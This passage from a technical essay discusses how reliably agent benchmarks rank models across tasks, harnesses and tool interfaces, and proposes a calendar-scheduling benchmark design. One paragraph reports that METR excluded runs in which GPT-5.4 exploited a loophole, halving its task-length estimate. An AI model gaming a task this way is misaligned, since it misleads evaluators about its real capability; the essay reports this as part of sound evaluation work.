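Claims about the percentage itself need a stricter formula. If I is the variance in difficulty between tasks, A the variance between harnesses, and IA the variance from tasks being easier in some harnesses than in others, then

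reliability of a score = M / (M + (I + IM)/nᵢ + (A + MA)/nₐ + (IA + e)/(nᵢnₐ))

The reliability of absolute scores can't be higher than the reliability of the ranking, because the formula for it has extra error terms in the denominator. Hardy and colleagues calculated it directly on the percentage scale. It was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even when they projected it to more tasks. A rule such as "deploy any model that scores above 70%" therefore has much weaker support than a ranking from the same data.

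High reliability also doesn't show that a benchmark represents real use, since a faulty grader can consistently rank models by the wrong thing. Hardy and colleagues say reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a valid test.

### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

A leaderboard that ranks models on agent work in general has another source of error, because a model may do unusually well on one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that such a ranking has a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine. If scores follow a bell curve, this raises the chance of ordering two models correctly from 73% to 83%. The Harbor-Index data showed the same general pattern.

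Putting the paper's average estimates into the formula with one harness roughly reproduces these projections, giving 0.46 and 0.76. Using two harnesses on all nine benchmarks, with half as many tasks to keep the number of runs the same, would raise the 0.76 to about 0.84. This calculation is only a guide, because the interaction between models and harnesses is so uncertain. Varying that interaction alone over its 95% interval gives projections from 0.58 to 0.90 for nine benchmarks in one harness.

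Pooling can also save money. Running the nine benchmarks cost over $47,000. According to Hardy and colleagues, using about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. When they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. A small test can therefore identify the stronger models cheaply, but it is less suitable for choosing the best one.

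To check whether the approach predicts other results, Hardy and colleagues compared two model rankings with four outside benchmarks. One ranked models by average score, and the other by estimated ability after accounting for the tasks, harnesses and benchmarks each model was tested on. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.46 for the first ranking and 0.79 for the second. The adjusted ranking agreed better with all four benchmarks, but each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from zero.

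Adding benchmarks helps less if the models score about the same on them. CORE-Bench Hard contributed the most to the pooled ranking, and removing it lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark. But CORE-Bench is now solved, so it probably distinguishes the best current models much less well. Testers should estimate reliability again whenever the models change.

### A comparison with every combination

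The medical experiment in *MedicalHarness* has no missing combinations. Five open-weight models each attempted 107 tasks in five harnesses, three times per task, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks cover clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and administrative work on simulated hospital and insurance websites. The experiment divides the variation in average scores into four parts:

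| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction of the two | Reruns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data processing | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the harness and its interaction with the model account for roughly 24% of the variation. The interaction's share is 11.9%, but about half of that could be noise. With five models, five harnesses and three runs, rerun noise alone would produce an apparent interaction of 16/50 of the rerun share, or 5.8% of the variation.

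After subtracting this noise for each kind of task, the shares imply that unlimited reruns in one harness would rank the models with a reliability ranging from 0.77 for patient histories to 0.95 for data processing. These ceilings are much higher than most of those from Hardy and colleagues, but the medical analysis averages the scores over tasks first, so it can't show how the ranking would change with new tasks. The models also differed greatly in ability. On the website tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 32% to 47% of the time, depending on the harness, while Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B never exceeded 4%.

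Finding the best harness was much harder than ranking the models. The study compared the best harness with the runner-up for each of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and the lead was clearly above zero in only two.

Much of the difference between harnesses came from whether the agent gave an answer. On calculations and patient histories, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses for the same model. On questions the agent answered in every harness, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten cases. Fixing how a harness collects answers might therefore make a comparison more reliable with less work than testing more harnesses.

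### Adding the tool surface

Hardy and colleagues did not treat the tool surface as a separate facet. Their analysis can be extended by adding a term for it, in the same way that they added one for benchmarks. Let MS be the variance from models doing relatively better with some tool surfaces than with others, nₛ the number of tool surfaces, and N the number of runs per model. Then

reliability = M / (M + IM/nᵢ + MA/nₐ + MS/nₛ + e/N)

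A complete version would have more terms, for example for a model that has trouble with one tool surface only in a particular harness.

No study covered here estimates MS, but *MedicalHarness* provides evidence that it isn't zero. In a separate experiment, two models used the same underlying tools in the same basic harness, either calling each tool directly or searching for a tool and then calling it through a general command named `tool_call`. On patient histories, the search version lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success by 14 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 6, though the 6-point drop could be chance. On the website tasks, Qwen's score stayed the same while GPT-OSS's fell by 15 points. The models usually found the right tool but called it by its own name, which the harness rejected.

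Suppose MS is 0.5 in the invented example, and the tester runs ten tasks in each of five harnesses, all with the same tool surface. The reliability is then 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.16 + 0.5 + 0.066), or 0.55 instead of 0.75. Adding tasks or harnesses could not raise it above 1/1.5, or 0.67.

The tester wouldn't see this problem in the results. With only one tool surface, a model that suits those tools looks like a better model, so the tester would estimate the variance between models as 1.5 and the reliability as 0.82. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who measure signals such as brain activity, calls such a condition a hidden facet. It recommends varying as many relevant conditions as possible to avoid overestimating reliability.

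For a company that will use only that tool surface, 0.82 is the right figure. In generalizability theory, the tool surface is then a fixed facet, and a model's fit with those tools counts as a real advantage. The results then apply only to the conditions tested. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) accepted the same restriction in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, where they studied ratings of creativity on two kinds of task and did not generalize to others.

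A public benchmark that aims to rank models for many users needs several tool surfaces, but not necessarily more runs. If the tester gives each of the five harnesses a different tool surface, the test still has 50 runs per model, and the reliability rises from 0.55 to 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.16 + 0.1 + 0.066), or 0.70. But then the tester can't tell whether a model did badly because of the harness or because of the tools. To separate the two, the tester has to run at least some harnesses with more than one tool surface, and some tool surfaces in more than one harness.

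## How can a benchmark cover more tool interfaces and failures?

A benchmark that ranks models for many users needs several tool interfaces and harnesses, but adding them without a plan produces scores that are hard to interpret. Designers should first decide what claim they want the benchmark to support. For example, finding out which model is best at scheduling requires a different test from deciding which scheduling assistant to buy, even if the tasks are the same.

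### What the test compares

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, divide this choice into two decisions. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*.) The candidate boundary separates what belongs to the thing under test from everything else. The condition policy states whether each outside factor stays fixed, is matched across candidates, or varies on purpose. Any other difference between two tests is a confound. The paper discusses models and complete systems, and the same reasoning extends to agent frameworks:

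| Question | Part of the candidate | Same for every candidate, or varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Which model should we build on? | The model and its reasoning setting | Harness, prompt, tools, data, limits |
| Which agent framework should we use? | The loop, context management and error handling | Models, tools, data, limits |
| Which finished assistant should we buy? | Model, harness, prompt and built-in tools | Tasks, calendar data, permissions, spending limit |

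Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same harness, the first model did better in that harness. But if each developer tuned its own harness, the four-point difference is between two complete systems, and the lower-scoring system may contain the better model.

What counts as a robustness test also depends on whether the benchmark evaluates a model or a finished assistant. Changing the system prompt tests whether a result about a model holds up, because the prompt is outside the model. A finished assistant includes its prompt, so changing the prompt creates a different assistant.

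### A shared harness or each developer's own

A shared harness lets researchers change only the model, so differences in scores come from the model, at least in that harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, moved seven benchmarks into such a harness, kept each benchmark's tasks and definition of success, and tested 15 models in over 400,000 runs.

Scores changed a lot in both directions. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the published results, but GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7% in UniACE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's wordier output delayed its calls or broke the required format. A harness can therefore be the same for every model and still suit some of them badly. The researchers acknowledge this and say that UniACE makes the harness's effect explicit but doesn't remove it. The published scores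 came from other teams' runs, so the harness may not explain the whole reversal.

One of their examples is better controlled because Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same research question, search tools and live web in two harnesses. In BFCL's harness, it stopped after 3 of the 20 steps allowed and answered "I do not know", the response the prompt specifies for when the model doesn't know. In UniACE's harness, where the prompt includes a worked example of repeated searching, it found the right answer in 5 steps.

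Testing each model in its developer's own harness is realistic, since many customers use the model that way. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, compares two Claude models in the leaderboard's shared harness and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. In the shared harness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 only 42%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78% even before the team corrected the grading, while Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than in the shared harness. Someone who used the shared-harness scores to choose a model for Claude Code would have picked the worse one.

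But a developer's own harness isn't always better. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the length of tasks agents can complete by how long they take humans, compared its general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple harness in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate one in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes still finished by offering the user more help.

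OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the choice of harness depend on the claim:

- To find out what a system can do at its best, testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use.
- To compare systems, they should fix the tasks, grading and budget, and use one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance.
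- To test safeguards, they should use the harness that a determined attacker would build.

OpenAI suggests comparing programming agents in an open-source harness such as its own Codex, and it asks outside testers to run OpenAI models in Codex at least once. Including a Codex run is reasonable because customers are likely to use those models that way. Using Codex as the only shared harness is riskier because it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models. Using harnesses from different developers reduces this problem.

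A benchmark can also publish separate rankings for models run in a reference harness and for complete systems. Zhu and colleagues recommend this because a combined list would mix answers to different questions.

### A design for the calendar task

Suppose a benchmark is meant to show which of four models is best at scheduling for people who connect an agent to Google Calendar through public tools. Each candidate is a model together with its reasoning setting, and the designer deliberately varies the tools, faults and harnesses.

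| Part of the design | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Tasks | Five from each of six families: moving a meeting, finding a time for a group, canceling, editing a repeating event, changing the guests, resolving a double booking | 30 |
| Tool surfaces | Two from each of four groups | 8 |
| Version of the tools | Original, renamed, split, merged | 4 |
| Faults | None, rate limit, stale data, lost reply after a change | 4 |
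| Harnesses | Two, from different developers | 2 |
| Runs of each combination | Identical reruns | 3 |

The designer needs to state which population the tool surfaces come from, such as all the MCP servers and command-line programs for Google Calendar listed in certain catalogs on a certain date. The designer then divides them by style (MCP or command line) and by size (up to 20 tools or commands, or more than 20), which gives the four groups. The designer picks three surfaces from each group, 12 in all, and holds back one per group for the final test.

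A simple random draw represents the tools developers publish, while giving popular tools a higher chance of selection represents the tools people install, which fits this claim better. Either way, the designer should report how many of the selected servers failed to start, because if they are replaced, the results describe only servers that work.

All the tool interfaces should act on the same copy of the calendar service. One grader can then compare the final records, whether the agent used `reschedule_event`, `manage_event` or a command line.

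To make the altered versions, the designer can split `manage_event` into separate tools for creating, updating and deleting events, or merge separate tools into one. The designer can also rename tools, slightly or completely. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaces tool names with synonyms, inserts small words such as articles, or uses anonymous identifiers. It also includes a case where a tool keeps its familiar name but the new description forbids the old use. That case belongs in a separate test because the tool no longer does the same job.

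A program should then complete every task on every version to confirm that each can be solved. This doesn't show that all the tools work, because the program may never use a faulty one. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked whether 34 tools that change records, from four benchmarks, behave as advertised. They confirmed seven defects, including two in τ²-bench that none of its reference solutions reached. In a clinical benchmark, a tool reported that each change had gone through although it wrote nothing, and the grader accepted that message as evidence. Designers should therefore also call each tool directly and compare the records before and after.

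### Cutting the cost of the full grid

The full grid has 8 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 256 conditions. Testing four models three times on each of 30 tasks in every condition would take 92,160 runs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of about $1.84 per run, the grid would cost about $170,000.

A balanced subset needs only 32 of the conditions, or 11,520 runs for about $21,000. In this one, the number in brackets is the harness:

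| Tool surface | Original | Renamed | Split | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MCP, A | No fault (1) | Rate limit (2) | Stale data (1) | Lost reply (2) |
| Small MCP, B | Stale data (2) | Lost reply (1) | No fault (2) | Rate limit (1) |
| Large MCP, A | Rate limit (1) | No fault (2) | Lost reply (1) | Stale data (2) |
| Large MCP, B | Lost reply (2) | Stale data (1) | Rate limit (2) | No fault (1) |
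| Small command line, A | Rate limit (1) | No fault (2) | Lost reply (1) | Stale data (2) |
| Small command line, B | Lost reply (2) | Stale data (1) | Rate limit (2) | No fault (1) |
| Large command line, A | No fault (1) | Rate limit (2) | Stale data (1) | Lost reply (2) |
| Large command line, B | Stale data (2) | Lost reply (1) | No fault (2) | Rate limit (1) |

Every surface appears once with each version of the tools, once with each fault and twice in each harness. Every version appears twice with each fault and four times in each harness. The tester can therefore separate the average effect of merging tools, for example, from that of lost replies.

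The subset loses most of the information about combinations. In the first row, the agent gets merged tools only when a reply is lost and only in harness 2. If a model does unexpectedly badly there, the results can't show whether merged tools are especially confusing on this surface or the surface handles lost replies especially badly. Strong combined effects can also distort the averages. If merging did unusual damage on the two surfaces where it coincides with lost replies, lost replies would look more harmful than they are.

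Testing 32 conditions is not enough to describe how surface, version, fault and harness all interact in pairs. With 32 conditions, the tester can make 31 independent comparisons for each model. The average effects of the four features use 14 of them (7 + 3 + 3 + 1), which leaves 17, but the pairwise interactions would take 64.

Because every model runs in all 32 conditions, the tester can still estimate how well each model suits each harness on average. But the tester can't determine from this subset whether that fit changes from one tool surface to another.

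Designers can add conditions to the subset to measure a combination of factors that matters to them. For example, harnesses retry failed calls differently, so a designer might want to know whether lost replies do more damage in one harness than in the other. Testing all eight original surfaces in both harnesses, with and without lost replies, takes 32 conditions. The subset already contains four of these, so adding the other 28 would nearly double the amount of testing.

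*TCARD* (2026) used a similar shortcut to test 15 optional instructions in a prompt, three at a time. It tried 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about how the instructions in the remaining pairs, at least 42 of them, interact.

### Environments written by a model

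Building the tasks and simulated services can cost more than running the agents, and a language model can do some of that work. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate Auto-ClawEval, a benchmark of 1,040 environments with simulated services such as email and a calendar. For each environment, the model wrote the instructions, starting data and scoring rules, and chose the tools. The model calls cost $80 in total.

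The paper says that generating environments is 13,800 times cheaper than having people write them. A generated environment costs about 8 cents, so a human-written one would have to cost about $1,060, or $530 an hour at the paper's estimate of two hours per task. Its time figures are easier to believe. They are 1.8 hours to generate 104 tasks and 208 hours for a person to write them, a factor of about 116. Neither comparison includes the work of building the simulated services, which came from Claw-Eval, an existing benchmark with human-written tasks.

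A program checks each environment for 12 kinds of structural fault. For example, it confirms that the tools exist, the scoring weights add up to 1, and no rule forbids an action that the scoring requires. If an environment fails, the system regenerates it, and discards it if it keeps failing. The reported validity of 100% therefore follows from the method and means only that the environments are well formed.

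The evidence that the tasks are good is weaker. A language model rated the generated tasks slightly higher than the human-written ones for clarity (3.54 against 3.38 out of 5) and for coherence between the instructions, tools and scoring (0.59 against 0.51 out of 1). But the model could not read the scoring code of the human-written tasks, and Li and colleagues say this explains the gap in coherence. A language model judges whether a task is feasible in a single call, and no check runs a reference solution.

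To look for unfair grading, the researchers read all 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4. They found no valid solution that the grader had rejected. In 43 of the runs, the agent used a wrong parameter name. This is useful evidence about whether the grader rejects valid solutions, but it doesn't cover solutions with fewer calls or a middling score, or bad runs that passed.

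The benchmark's simulated faults also do little to distinguish between agents. Its services disrupt 25% of calls with rate limits, server errors or delays, but every model and harness averaged a perfect recovery score. None of these faults returns a plausible but wrong result, which is the kind of fault that agents in ToolMaze handled worst. Recovery makes up 20% of the total score, and an agent that meets no faults gets full marks for it, so an agent that did nothing would score at least 0.2 out of 1 as long as it broke no safety rule.

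Li and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight harnesses, where it scored from 53.2% to 69.0%, and in a basic loop, where it scored 53.3%. The harnesses also differed in how they provided the tools. One had them built in, some used an MCP server, and others relied on written instructions for calling the services from a command line. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores how much of the 16-point range came from the harness and how much from the tool surface. The calendar design tests every surface in both harnesses so that these effects can be separated.

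The results also show that a small version of a benchmark can rank models differently from the full set. MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6% on the full set and 51.4% on a 104-task version, while MiniMax M2.7 scored 49.4% and 44.9%. Both differences are larger than the paper's stated figure of less than 2%.

Automatic audits can find some of the faults that structural checks miss. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 20.6% of the tasks for agents and tool use. A typical fault is an instruction to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed.

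These percentages are only estimates, because the auditor makes mistakes. In a test on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 with the earlier Opus 4.6, it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently fixed. People checked 11 of its other findings there and fully confirmed 8. An audit like this can help designers choose which tasks to check, but a person should still decide whether to remove a task.

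### What to publish

A benchmark should report its main result as a table of scores by condition, with the average and the range. For the calendar benchmark, the table would give each model a score for every tool interface, version, fault and harness, so readers could look up the conditions closest to their own.

A benchmark should report the score for the worst condition separately, but picking the lowest of 32 scores exaggerates how bad that condition is. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% in every condition. With 90 independent runs per condition, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/90), or 4.8 points, and the lowest of the 32 scores would average about 60%. The tester should rerun the worst condition and publish the new score.

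A benchmark report should give cost alongside the success rate. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At $0.50 an attempt, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $1 per success. The report should also state the token and time limits and whether scores were still rising at those limits. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test that OpenAI cites, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

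Testers should also say which successes they disqualified. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR excluded runs in which the model had exploited a loophole, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers need both figures to see how much the estimate depends on the decision to exclude those runs.

A benchmark's name isn't enough to identify a test, because tasks, graders, harnesses and model services all change. When METR (2026) re-estimated its models after revising its tasks and software, its estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the two estimates covered slightly different sets of models. Zhu and colleagues recommend running several candidates on both the old and new versions of a benchmark. If the scores all shift by about the same amount and the ranking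 stays stable, the results can form one series. Otherwise, the new version should start a new series.

Finally, testers should publish the logs, so that others can look for faulty tools and grading errors. The leaderboard page for *CORE-Bench Hard* offers encrypted logs with instructions for decrypting them. Encryption makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data.

### Objections to a broader test

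A broad test spreads its runs over many conditions, so it gives little information about each one. The calendar design runs each task three times in a condition, and three successes out of three give a 95% lower bound of only 37% on the success rate. That imprecision is acceptable for ranking models, because the ranking averages over all the conditions. A company that has already chosen its tools and harness should use most of its runs on that one configuration to measure consistency and find rare failures.

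The altered tools may also be harder or easier to use than the originals. Renaming tools usually leaves the number of calls unchanged, but merging or splitting them can change it, as with the home-security request. Designers can record the shortest solution for each version and compare versions that need the same number of calls. Any remaining difference in difficulty can distort a test of whether a model has memorized tool names, but it should count when the test measures how well the model will do with the tools people have.

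Developers could train models on this kind of variation. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains a model to choose equivalent actions when the same task comes with different tool names. The higher score reflects a real improvement if the skill carries over to unfamiliar tools. A model that has learned only the benchmark's own kinds of renaming should score lower on the interfaces the designer held back, though four such interfaces can reveal only a large drop. The hidden test should also include new tasks and a kind of alteration that the public test doesn't use. The CORE-Bench team prepared a private set of different scientific papers to open once an agent passed 80% on the public set.

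A sample of public tools also goes out of date as developers change old servers and publish new ones. A designer could sample new surfaces every few months and keep a few old ones so that versions of the benchmark can be compared. Scores on the old surfaces show whether models are improving on the same tools, and scores on the new ones show how well models handle the tools now in use. If the two sets of scores diverge, the older set has probably become too familiar to the models, or the tools themselves have changed.
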